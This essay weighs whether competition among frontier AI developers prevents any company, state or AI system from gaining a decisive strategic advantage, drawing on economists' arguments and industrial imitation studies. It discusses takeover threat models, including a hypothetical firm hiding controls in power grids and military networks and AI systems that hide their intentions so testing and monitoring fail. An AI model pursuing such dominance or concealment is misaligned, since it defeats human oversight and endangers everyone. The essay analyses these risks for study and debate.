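# Will competition stop any single AI developer from gaining a decisive advantage?

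## What would a decisive advantage in AI be?

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they compete for customers, researchers and chips. Some writers on the risks of AI fear that this competition could end with one company, government or AI system so far ahead that nobody else could resist it. Many economists doubt it. In most industries, rivals copy a good product, new firms enter and the pioneer's advantage shrinks. Robin Hanson and Tyler Cowen are among the economists who expect AI to follow much the same pattern.

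The usual term for this outcome, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, her notes on the chapter for an online reading group, separates two of Bostrom's questions: whether one project will gain such an advantage, and whether it will then use the advantage to form a "singleton", a single global authority strong enough to solve the world's large coordination problems. The definition covers only what an actor could do, so a government that was able to conquer the world but chose not to would still meet it. Because "other" advantages such as money, territory or soldiers also count, AI need supply only part of the total.

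Later work has proposed both stricter and looser standards. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires an effective counter to every possible move by the opponents. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, uses a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to threaten human society with catastrophe without ruling it. The difference matters for the economists' case because competition might prevent world domination and still leave several actors who could each kill hundreds of millions of people.

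### The developers and their computers

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models. In late 2026 the leading three are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta (Muse) and xAI, now merged with the rocket company SpaceX, also compete near the front. The main Chinese developers are Moonshot AI (Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Zhipu (GLM) and Tencent (Hy). Several of them release open-weight models, which means they publish the parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with the hardware can run the model.

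All of these companies need compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Analysts often count it in equivalents of the H100, a chip made by Nvidia. The largest owners of data centres, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. Google and Meta develop frontier models on their own machines, while Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their compute from other firms.

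### Market share, a capability lead, and power

People who say a company is "winning" at AI may mean that it has most of the customers, that it has the best model, or that it will soon be able to dictate to everyone else. The first is market share, the company's fraction of sales or users. The second is a capability lead, the gap between its model and the next developer's in test scores or months. The third is the power to get its way even if all the others resist together. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case of this power.

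A decisive advantage in AI would be power over everyone else, which is different from a large market share or a lead in capability. A hypothetical company, Harrow, could have each of these at different times. At first, phone makers install its assistant on most new handsets and seven in ten users never change it. Harrow has only a large market share, since two rivals sell models that do better on every test. It spends the profits on research and builds a model eight months ahead of any other, but the model costs so much to run that only a few laboratories buy it. The phone contracts lapse and Harrow's share falls to three per cent. It now has a capability lead, but a court can still fine it and the owner of its data centre can still cut the power. Years later, its rivals have overtaken it and it has no customers. But while its model was ahead, Harrow used it to hide controls in the electricity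 grids and military networks of every large country, and nobody knows how to remove them. Those controls give Harrow a decisive advantage, even with an outdated model and no sales.

The story's ending is far-fetched, but the gap between ability and sales has a commercial cause, which is that customers have good reason to buy a less able model for routine work. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has the top score in the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It is also the most expensive of the 73 models listed in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, at $26.54 per test task. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had found that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of the top model at the time for about an eighth of the cost. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model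 Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already cannot justify the price of Fable 5.2.

### How to measure a lead

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The best models soon solve nearly all of any single benchmark, and it then no longer separates them. To avoid this problem, the research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one score for a model's general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who took different tests. Epoch AI explains that the calculation uses the same set of results to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, so success on a hard benchmark raises a model's score more than success on an easy one. METR, an independent evaluator, instead measures a model's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of four hours succeeds on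 about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

If AI progress speeds up, a follower can stay the same number of months behind the leader while falling further behind in ability. Suppose the best models gain two points a month on some index and a follower is six points behind, so it needs three months to reach the leader's current level. If progress then speeds up to ten points a month and the follower is still three months behind, the gap grows to thirty points. This arithmetic underlies one of Bostrom's main arguments, as Grace summarizes it, that when progress accelerates, a project that started only slightly later may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of humans. Evidence that followers stay a few months behind therefore doesn't show that the gap in ability will stay small, unless the pace of progress also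 holds steady.

Which company leads also depends on the test. In mid-November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first with 65 points, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second with 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third with 60. Kan and colleagues, whose benchmark contains 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and law, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they thought it bad at software engineering. On the website Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, Google's models took the top three places in the week to 22 November, Meta came fourth and Fable 5.2 seventh, according to the Chinese news report *AI大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026). Arena uses Elo ratings, and by the usual Elo formula the 24-point gap between first and seventh place means that users would choose the top model over Fable 5.2 about 53 times in 100.

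The measured gap between models can also depend on the benchmark. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October 2026, adding harder tests and more private questions, the gap between the leader and the best model from an open-weight developer grew from 3 points to 12. Moonshot had not yet published the weights of that model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best models that anyone could download were 26 points behind the leader.

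### Who might hold the advantage

The worry is that a company, a state, or an AI system acting for itself could gain a decisive advantage. Bostrom's theory covers all three, and *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his book, points out that he treats human beings, governments and computers alike as contestants for the advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion in a similar way. Adherents of what it calls the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to overpower all others. Those who hold the extinction doctrine expect equally fast progress, but think the builders will lose control and the AI itself will become dominant.

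Economists made their argument mainly about companies, and it fits companies best. A company's customers can leave, its engineers can take jobs elsewhere, and investors can fund a competitor. It is also subject to a government with police and courts. In the discussion below Grace's notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano judged that a dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing the world's resources without serious consequences.

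States compete mainly through armament, espionage and threats, not prices. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) name two conditions for a state to gain a decisive military advantage from superintelligence. Its military capability would have to rise extremely rapidly, because rivals could match a gradual rise with their own projects, and the new capability would have to undermine nuclear deterrence. Like the economists, they treat an advantage as relative to what rivals achieve in the meantime, but rival states may respond by bombing a data centre.

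Competition between companies is only indirectly relevant to whether an AI system acting on its own could gain a decisive advantage. Grace notes that the copies of one AI program could together outdo all of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different owners would control different copies. Technologies usually spread this way. This protection would fail if the copies pursued a common aim of their own. A market in which ten rival firms all licensed the same model would then be little safer than a monopoly.

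### What a prior is

The economists base their prior for AI, meaning what they expect before looking at AI itself, on the record of other industries. Christiano, who contributed a dissenting passage to Grace's notes, based his on technology in general. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime stay with one country or coalition, and that small groups seldom gain a decisive advantage from them. Anyone who predicts such an advantage from AI therefore has to explain why AI is unusual.

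Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability. Suppose, for illustration, that one new technology in fifty lets a single actor dominate, so the odds that AI is such a technology start at 1 to 49. If we then observe something five times as likely if AI is such a technology as if it is not, the rule multiplies the odds by five, to 5 to 49, and the probability rises from 2 per cent to about 9. An observation that is equally likely in both cases should leave the probability unchanged. Some of the evidence about AI may be of this kind. In the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, a small lead becomes unassailable only after AI systems take over most of the work of AI research. People who accept the doctrine and people who doubt it would then both expect a close race before that point, so seeing one should not change either side's view much.

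The choice of comparison cases is also open to argument. A reader of Grace's notes proposed the Spanish in sixteenth-century America, where a few hundred men overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires. Others replied that epidemics and large numbers of local allies explained much of the Spanish success. Someone who starts from conquests will put the initial odds of a decisive advantage higher than someone who starts from the software industry, and so will need less evidence to become alarmed.

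### The chain from a lead to domination

To gain a decisive advantage, a developer would have to take a lead, keep or extend it, and turn it into power over everyone else. Competition could prevent any of these steps. If the chances were one in two for the first step, one in five for the second and one in five for the third, each given the steps before it, the chance of all three would be one in fifty. The steps are not independent, though. An event that made a lead grow very fast would also leave rivals less time to organise against the leader, making both the second and third steps more likely.

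If several developers with similar compute and methods reach each new level of capability at about the same time, none gains a notable lead. When one does get ahead, imitation can reduce its lead. Published research and departing staff both create what economists call spillovers, knowledge that one firm produces and others use without paying its full cost. Open-weight models give rivals a finished product to study and build on. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a follower learn from a leader that publishes neither its research nor its weights.

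Other forces could preserve or widen a lead. Frontier AI might be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. A more dramatic possibility is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. A sudden explosion of this kind in a single system's ability is informally called "foom".

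Even a large and lasting lead might not give a project a decisive advantage, because the rest of the world has far more resources. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. That would make its budget equivalent to ten trillion dollars, still a modest fraction of world output. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. A richer project would need a smaller jump. If no project manages it, the world stays multipolar, with several AI actors of comparable power.

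A lead in AI gives a decisive advantage only if it lasts long enough to be converted into power. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the writer Dan Wang, who doubts the idea of a decisive strategic advantage for this reason. He argues that Chinese laboratories are behind American ones, but not by years, and that unless the advantage is decisive immediately, America may be no more able to keep superintelligence to itself than it was to keep the atomic bomb. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, and those four years did not give it command of the world.

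## Who argues that competition will prevent it?

Several economists expect competition to keep AI leads small. Jason Furman of Harvard, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, and Brad DeLong of Berkeley argue that the market for AI is competitive and that no company looks likely to dominate it. Robin Hanson and Tyler Cowen, both at George Mason University, go further and think the catastrophes that people fear from a runaway AI are unlikely. David Sacks, an investor who was advising the White House on AI when he wrote on the subject, and Ramez Naam, a technologist who writes about AI and clean energy, make similar arguments.

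### Small ventures in a large economy

Hanson restated his position in March 2023 in "AI risk, again", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. ChatGPT was a few months old, and many people in his Twitter feed thought that releasing such a model might have killed everyone. Hanson also expects AI to be a major technology. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, or grows a little under 5 per cent a year. He expects that some time in the next few centuries it will go through a transition lasting about a decade and then double every few months, most likely because of AI. If it doubled every three months, it would grow sixteenfold in a year.

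Hanson doubts that this growth would happen inside one company. Innovations have nearly always been tiny compared with the whole economy, which he thinks is why its doubling time has stayed so steady. Ventures have been small too, so he expects a great many AI ventures, one of which could go badly wrong without ruining the rest of the world.

His opponents, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he had debated on the subject years earlier, think that one small venture might find one extremely potent innovation and grow from almost nothing to more power than the rest of the world combined. For this "foom" to end in human extinction, Hanson says, a good deal more would have to be true:

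- The venture stops all others from using its key innovation while it is growing.
- The new system is far more intelligent than any other in almost every important area, and it can also manage the enormous coordination problems inside itself.
- The system is a full agent with its own plans and goals, and more than a tool.
- Before the explosion, tests show that it behaves as its owners want. Afterwards its behaviour bears almost no relation to their wishes.
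- The usual testing and monitoring fail to reveal the change or to stop it, because the explosion is too fast or because the system has been hiding its intentions.

Of the conditions on Hanson's list, only secrecy and all-round ability affect whether anyone gains a decisive advantage. The others concern how the owners might lose control of their system. A company with an AI that stayed obedient could dominate the world without meeting any of these other conditions, so the list is a stronger argument against extinction than against domination by a company.

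The secrecy condition matters most for competition, and how much it matters depends on how fast the venture grows. A venture that starts with a millionth of the world economy needs about twenty doublings to match everyone else. If it doubles every month and its rivals learn its technique after six months, it will have grown 64-fold by then, to less than 0.01% of the world economy. If it doubles every week, the same six months allow 26 doublings, more than it needs to match everyone else. The history of other innovations is a fair guide to how fast ideas leak, but a poorer guide to how far an AI venture could grow before they do.

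Hanson grants that a foom is "logically possible" but thinks people give it far too much credence, given how little it resembles past experience. He admits that the rise of humans, farming and industry may each have come from a single innovation. But those were the three biggest innovations in history, he says, and each time large parts of the relevant world grew together. That pattern fits farming and industry better than the rise of humans, after which one kind of human replaced all the others. He also thinks that a transition lasting a decade would leave plenty of time for ordinary testing to expose problems. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that he expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, so it was the wrong time to spend heavily on AI risk.

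Liron Shapira, who takes Yudkowsky's side, answered within days in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023). He asks what rule allows anyone to settle the matter with growth trends. To find out whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill all of humanity, he argues, we would calculate the energy released and the damage, and nobody would object that wrecking the world economy in minutes would break a trend of slow economic transitions. Shapira also thinks that a superintelligence could build its own productive economy from scratch, so the size of the existing one sets no limit. A commenter under the post, apparently Hanson, replies that Shapira offers no other basis for estimating the rates and appeals only to uncertainty.

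The bomb shows that a trend cannot rule out a mechanism that has never operated before. But physicists can calculate what a bomb will do, and nobody has an equally good theory of self-improving AI. Forecasts of its effects must therefore rely on either a rough guide from history or a guess about the mechanism.

### Models that overtake one another

Cowen relies on more recent evidence. On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". His main point, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), was that the fear of one model dominating all others now looked far-fetched. Cowen reprinted Sacks' whole post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, under the title *David Sacks is correct*.

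Sacks argued against the theory of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model leaves all the others behind. He observed that the leading models had similar benchmark scores. Companies also kept overtaking each other with new versions, which he said "shouldn't be possible" in a rapid take-off. He added that the models were specialising, some in coding and some in mathematics, and that none was becoming all-knowing. He quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expects a balance of power between combinations of humans and AI.

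Sacks also wrote that open-weight models gave 80 to 90 per cent of the capability at 10 to 20 per cent of the cost, and that start-ups would build specialised products on top of the general models. He said AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, so they needed people to prompt them and check their work. He counted five major American companies at the frontier. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, could not tell which five he meant and listed eight candidates.

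Sacks was more cautious after his opening, writing that the race was dynamic and "could change", that nothing guaranteed continued decentralisation, and that the market might shrink to a few players once the investment boom ended. He most feared an alliance of corporate and state power that censored and controlled people, and he thought several strong companies would make it harder to form. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Sacks, reports in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode* that the hosts of the All-In podcast, including Sacks, repeatedly agreed that AI poses a real existential risk.

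Cowen adds only a few sentences of his own to the post. He wrote that he was pleased with GPT-5, but that it did not show that the more extreme scenarios for AI, destructive or utopian, were correct, "quite the contrary". He called the responses to Sacks "rather unconvincing" without saying which ones he had read or what was wrong with them.

He also has reasons for calm unrelated to competition. In a keynote described in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he argued that because of human bottlenecks, AI will raise annual growth only from about 2 per cent to about 2.5. An economy would then double in about 28 years instead of 35. Sumner (2026), in *July 2026 links*, quotes him comparing AIs to pets that live alongside people, an arrangement he doesn't expect to change soon, though "it may not be that way forever".

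Hanson and Cowen both reject the runaway scenario, but they expect very different futures. Hanson is thinking about centuries and Cowen about a shorter period, so their views don't strictly contradict each other. Evidence that AI was about to make the economy grow very fast would undermine Cowen's argument but leave Hanson's mostly intact.

In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)* (2026), Naam counts 14 changes of the top model on AI benchmarks within twelve months, with the lead passing among four companies. Each leader lasted 26 days on average. He calls AI perhaps the most competitive technology market ever, and argues that no company has shown it can turn a lead in capability, market share or usage into faster progress.

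Another of Naam's views is harder to reconcile with the argument that competition will prevent a decisive advantage. He thinks that larger models and more computing power alone are unlikely to produce superintelligence, and that it will take breakthroughs in algorithms. Once rivals know about an algorithm, they can copy it more cheaply than a data centre. Until then, a breakthrough is the kind of powerful secret that Hanson's opponents have in mind. If progress came mostly from spending on hardware, rivals could at least see the data centres being built.

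A crowded field can also be temporary. After summarizing Sacks, Axios pointed to internet search, where Google arrived after other companies seemed well established and then came to dominate the market. An observer could have said correctly that the lead changed often among the early search engines, but that would have been a poor basis for predicting what came next.

### A lead that did not compound

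OpenAI's history is a test of whether a lead can reinforce itself. In the summer of 2023 it had the best model and far more users than its rivals. DeLong's *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* (2026) begins its discussion of what happened next with a "flywheel" described by the technology analyst Ben Thompson. A company with a better product attracts more customers, learns from them how to improve the product, and so attracts still more. Eventually its rivals survive only because it prefers high margins to taking their remaining customers. This continues only if the company keeps gaining from its size and accumulated experience. On this theory, OpenAI should have learnt from its many users and pulled further ahead.

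DeLong cites the investor Paul Kedrosky, who calculated from the Epoch Capabilities Index that the best model's lead over the 90th-percentile model had fallen from 26 per cent to 6 per cent. DeLong concludes that, if this is the right measure, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. He expects the profits to go to companies that build systems around their own data and procedures and treat the general model as a replaceable part. He takes this idea from Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, and admits that Nadella has a commercial interest in it.

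DeLong says explicitly that the feedback he has in mind runs through customers and human programmers, and that the model is not improving itself. The failure of OpenAI's flywheel is therefore good evidence that a large user base doesn't produce a runaway lead, but weak evidence about a laboratory whose models do the research, because that laboratory could improve its models without customers. DeLong makes no claim about that case. In *Rashomon-AI* (2026), he calls his view of AI fallible, recalls wrongly expecting Uber to be a bust, and says that anyone offering guarantees "is selling snake oil".

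Furman had expected AI to entrench the technology giants, but in a February 2026 New York Times essay, "The Race to Dominate A.I. Is Brutally Competitive", he wrote that he had been wrong. According to the summary in the Bretton Woods Committee's *I thought I understood AI Companies. I couldn’t have been more wrong*, he cited easy switching between products, competition from open models and steeply falling costs. He left open whether the companies would make money, and said regulation might still be needed to manage the risks.

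Furman explained the mechanism that September to Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*. Facebook and similar services had powerful network effects, meaning that each user made the service more valuable to the others. A ChatGPT user, by contrast, loses nothing when a friend prefers Claude, and can switch fairly easily. Furman notes that AI companies' valuations and spending look like those of firms hoping to win most of the market, but he thinks it far from certain that any of them will. He expects copying between countries too, with China and America learning from each other's discoveries.

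But similar products do not guarantee a competitive market. A reader of DeLong's post pointed out that Google's search engine is hardly 26 per cent better than Bing, yet Google's margins have not collapsed. A commenter on Shapira's reply to Hanson noted that operating systems, browsers and databases have each ended up with three to five major suppliers, and thought there was a real chance that one AI company would take more than 80 per cent of its market. Market share falls far short of power over everyone else, but a company with most of the revenue could pay for most of the research.

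Furman himself makes a more important exception, for cybersecurity and military espionage. He compares the frontier laboratories to makers of ever faster cars. The difference between 100 and 500 miles an hour matters only to racing drivers, and most customers can likewise make do with a model well short of the best. But in those two fields, he told Sweet, having the very best is "really important", and the second best may not work at all. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare agree with him that AI knowledge is leaky and that the race has no finish line, yet they describe military AI as a continuing accumulation of dangerous capabilities. Developers could therefore compete fiercely over routine office work while one of them held a lead in breaking into computers, where even a small lead might give it power over others.

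### The argument step by step

None of these writers sets out the whole argument, but their claims fit together as follows:

1. Knowledge of how to build AI reaches rivals quickly.
2. Several rivals have the money, computing power and skill to use it.
3. A lead does not feed on itself: being ahead does not make a developer's next advance come sooner than its rivals' advances.
4. So any lead in capability will be small and short.
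5. To gain power over everyone else, a developer would need a large or lasting lead.
6. So no company, state or AI system will gain a decisive advantage.
7. AI could cause a catastrophe only if somebody or something had such an advantage.
8. So a catastrophe is unlikely.

Furman and DeLong argue only that leads will be small and short. Naam also predicts a world of many AI systems, and warns that AI will be hard to control in such a world. Separately, he doubts that self-improvement will become a runaway process. Sacks cites the close race to dismiss the fear of a single dominant AI, with the caveats already described. Hanson and Cowen conclude that there is less reason to fear catastrophe.

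Hanson reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. He wrote shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4, when the close race that impressed Sacks and Naam had hardly begun, so he did not rely on it as evidence. The later record is therefore a fair test of his expectation that rivals would catch up, and so far it has supported him.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the market to safety. Leads have not been self-reinforcing so far, but people did most of the research in that period, and the pattern may not hold when AI does the work. Even if it does hold, Step 7 is doubtful, because Sotala's "major strategic advantage" would be enough for a catastrophe. Furman tells Sweet that systems going rogue would be a shared problem for the United States and China, and competition between the two countries does not remove that risk.

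### Does a close race count against a take-off?

Sacks is right that a rapid take-off was not under way in August 2025, since a model quickly improving itself would not have kept losing first place. To conclude that no take-off is coming, he would also need to show that the people he criticises expected one to have started by then.

In March 2023 Shapira wrote that AI below human-level general intelligence had little bearing on his main concern. He expected a threshold somewhere near human level, beyond which progress would drive further progress. He compared AI nearing this threshold to a pile of uranium nearing the point where a chain reaction sustains itself. Like the dominance doctrine, this view predicts an ordinary commercial race until AI reaches the threshold.

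A made-up example illustrates how much a close race should then matter. Suppose that before 2025 someone gave a 10 per cent chance to a take-off already visible by that year, 20 per cent to one that would start only when AI did most of the research, and 70 per cent to no take-off. Suppose also that a close race in 2025 was unlikely if take-off came early and equally likely in the other two cases.

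| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of a close race in 2025 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early take-off | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Later take-off | 20% | 80% | 22% |
| No take-off | 70% | 80% | 77% |

The last column applies Bayes' rule. The close race nearly rules out the early take-off and makes the later one slightly more likely, so the total probability of a take-off falls from 30 per cent to about 23. Sacks and Cowen have good evidence against the prediction that a single AI would break away at about the level of GPT-5, but very little against Shapira.

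If Shapira's theory predicts an ordinary race right up to the threshold, then rapid but ordinary progress doesn't support it either, and he needs separate reasons to believe that the threshold exists. Forecasts of faster change did fare badly in 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz, in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* (2025), defends the view that AI is advancing quickly, but calls that prediction definitively false and puts the share nearer 40 per cent.

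Several writers on AI objected to the reading of GPT-5 that Sacks had published and Cowen had endorsed. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* (2025) put the model exactly on the exponential trend in METR's time horizons and warned that people like Sacks might acquire a false sense of security. This objection is about how fast AI is improving, but Sacks's main evidence was about the gap between developers, which can stay small while all of them advance quickly. The two are easy to confuse because each advance looks small when several developers are close together. As Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* notes, people compared GPT-5 with competitors' models from the previous few months rather than with GPT-4.

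In *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (2025), Mowshowitz made an objection that bears more directly on competition. A company can sell cheap products to ordinary customers while trying to build AI that matches human ability, so strong business competition doesn't show that it has given up the larger aim. The released models may also be a poor guide to the best ones. He argued that a laboratory with an exceptional model for coding and research might be in no hurry to release it, since its competitors would use it too. If so, the public rankings that Sacks and Naam rely on could stay close while the gap between the laboratories' best models grew.

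The mechanism in dispute was only beginning to operate when Sacks wrote. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecast that the major American laboratories would automate large parts of their research and engineering, and that their effective workforces would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. A close race from then on is better evidence than a close race in 2025, and the more of the research AI does, the better the evidence. If AI did nearly all the research at several laboratories and they still kept overtaking one another, Sacks's observation would count heavily against Shapira's view as well.

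## Why do economists expect a leader's advantage to be small and short?

Decades of research on ordinary industries have led economists to believe that rivals soon learn what a leader knows and can use it. Most of that research covers American manufacturers of goods such as drugs, chemicals and electronics between the 1960s and the 1990s.

A company with a better product can charge more for it than it costs to make, and the profit attracts rivals. A rival enters if it expects to earn more than its own version will cost to develop. That cost is usually below the pioneer's, because the rival already knows the product is possible, can buy one and take it apart, and can skip the approaches that failed.

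Suppose a company spends $100 million developing a product that a rival can copy for $65 million. A single seller would earn $200 million from it, two sellers $80 million each and three sellers $50 million each. A second seller would make a profit and a third would lose money, so only one rival will enter. The pioneer then expects to earn $80 million, and it recovers its $100 million only if it first has the market to itself for a while. A head start can therefore be worth a lot of money even when everyone expects it to end.

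### How quickly rivals learn and copy

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how fast their secrets got out. On average, rivals knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they generally knew in detail how the new product or process worked.

A rival that knows how a product works still has to build its own. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield reviews a 1981 study in which he, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner examined 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, legally imitating a product cost about 65 per cent as much as developing it and took about 70 per cent as long. For the 14 products that no one had yet imitated, the imitation figures are the innovators' estimates.

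Imitation costs varied widely between products. For about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent as much as the original development. About one product in seven cost at least as much to copy as to invent, often because the innovator had know-how, gained through long experience, that no patent disclosed.

Together, Mansfield's figures give a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. If a product takes three years to develop, a rival that hears of the project after 15 months and needs 70 per cent as long will launch about four months after the original. A rival that waits until the full details are available, a year after the launch, will be about three years behind. The four months is probably too short, since a rival working from rumours would take longer than one with the finished product in front of it. But both figures fit another finding of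 the 1981 study, that competitors had copied 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years.

Patents gave the firms only modest protection from imitators. The firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 per cent. The increase was about 30 per cent for prescription drugs and 7 per cent for electronics and machinery. For about half the innovations, the firms thought patents had delayed the first imitator by no more than a few months.

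Scientific ideas also move between firms, though more slowly by the available measure. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) measured how long it took other papers to cite papers from 200 American companies with large research budgets. When one company cited another's paper, the most common lag was 3.3 years. For patents it was 4.8 years. These lags include the time the citing researchers took to do and publish their own work. When a company cited its own earlier papers, the lag was 1.8 years, about a year and a half shorter than when it cited another company's. Some of that difference comes from journal delays, which insiders can avoid.

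A chemical process may run for decades, so a leak within a year is quick, but a year would be slow in AI, where by Naam's count the lead changes every few weeks. The manufacturing studies are good evidence that followers catch up, but economists who expect AI leads to last only a few months must also assume that AI knowledge spreads faster than industrial knowledge did.

### How companies protect a head start

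Companies still pay to go first, even when copying is this cheap, because lead time and experience can help protect their innovations. In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (2013, a reprint of a 1987 paper), Levin, Klevorick and colleagues surveyed 650 research executives in 130 lines of business, who rated ways of protecting an innovation on a seven-point scale. For new production processes, executives in four-fifths of the industries rated lead time and the cost savings from experience above 4.3, while those in only a fifth rated patents above 4. For new products, executives rated lead time, experience and good sales and service well above patents. They rated secrecy below patents, because a company has to show a product to its customers.

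Executives therefore treated a head start itself as protection. Levin and colleagues also found that the value of lead time had little to do with how long copying took or how much it cost, and suggest that being first can be profitable even when copying is fairly quick. This is compatible with economists' expectation of a short advantage, because a short advantage can still repay the investment.

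Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh repeated the survey in 1994 with 1,478 research laboratories. Their paper, *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), gives the share of innovations for which each method had worked. Secrecy and lead time each worked for just over 50 per cent of product innovations, and patents worked for the smallest share. For processes, secrecy was clearly the most effective method.

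Secrecy ranked much higher than it had in the earlier survey. Among large firms in the 33 industries that both surveys covered, secrecy had not ranked first or second as a way to protect products in any industry, but by 1994 it did in 24. Cohen and colleagues do not know why. The two surveys worded their questions differently, but a separate National Science Foundation survey in 1995 also put secrecy just behind lead time. This trend counts against the economists' argument, because companies that can rely more on secrecy will leak less.

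Levin and colleagues also asked how many companies could copy an innovation. The median answer was six to ten for a typical innovation and three to five for a major one. Executives rated a company's own research as the best way to learn what a rival had done, so a company without a laboratory is poorly placed to imitate. In some industries, complexity seems to have been enough of a barrier to copying. Guided missiles, for example, were very expensive to duplicate even though patents offered them little protection. A handful of capable rivals can still prevent one company from getting far ahead, but losing two or three of them would matter much more than in a crowded industry.

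### Why a leader may have less reason to innovate

Leaders may also try less hard than newcomers to innovate. Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a secure monopolist gains less from a new process than a competitive firm would. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist's new profits partly replace profits it already had. If a monopolist earns $60 million a year and an invention would raise this to $100 million, it gains $40 million. A newcomer who took over the market with the same invention would gain the full $100 million. If the invention cost the equivalent of $70 million a year, only the newcomer would pay for it.

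The replacement effect depends on the monopolist being secure. Suppose the monopolist expects that, if it does nothing, the newcomer will succeed, leaving the monopolist with $10 million a year and the newcomer with $50 million. Getting there first is then worth $90 million to the monopolist and only $50 million to the newcomer, so a threatened leader can have the stronger motive. The replacement effect should slow a company that is far ahead of its rivals, but it gives little reason to expect slackness in a close race such as the one among AI developers.

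Arrow's result may also fail for new products, as opposed to cheaper ways of making old ones. *Product Innovation Incentives* uses theoretical models to compare a monopolist that would sell both the old and the new product with a newcomer that would sell only the new one, in competition with the old. In one of these models, the monopolist has the greater incentive to innovate exactly when the new product is better than the old one. New AI models are usually better than the ones they replace, so this exception could usually apply to AI. All of these comparisons also assume that the innovator wants profit. A government or an AI system seeking power would not hold back from innovating to protect its existing sales.

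### Gaps that last

Companies in the same business differ widely in productivity, which suggests that knowledge does not spread easily between them. Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, compared factories within narrowly defined American industries. On average, the factory at the 90th percentile of productivity produced 1.92 times as much as the one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs of labour, machinery and materials. Other researchers found ratios above five in China and India.

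Output per worker varies still more, partly because some factories have more machinery. The Conversable Economist blog post *The Dispersion of High and Low Productivity Firms Within an Industry* (2019) reports that in 1977 a factory at the 90th percentile produced about four times as much per worker as one at the 10th. In later data, a factory at the 75th percentile still produced about 2.4 times as much per worker as one at the 25th.

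Productivity differences between firms also persist. Estimates reported by Syverson imply that a factory keeps, on average, roughly 60 to 80 per cent of its advantage, measured in logarithms, from one year to the next. If the same fraction remained each year, half of the advantage would be gone after about 16 months to three years. More productive firms are also more likely to survive. New techniques spread slowly too. Mansfield found that it generally took more than ten years for all the major American companies in coal, steel, railways and brewing to start using an important one.

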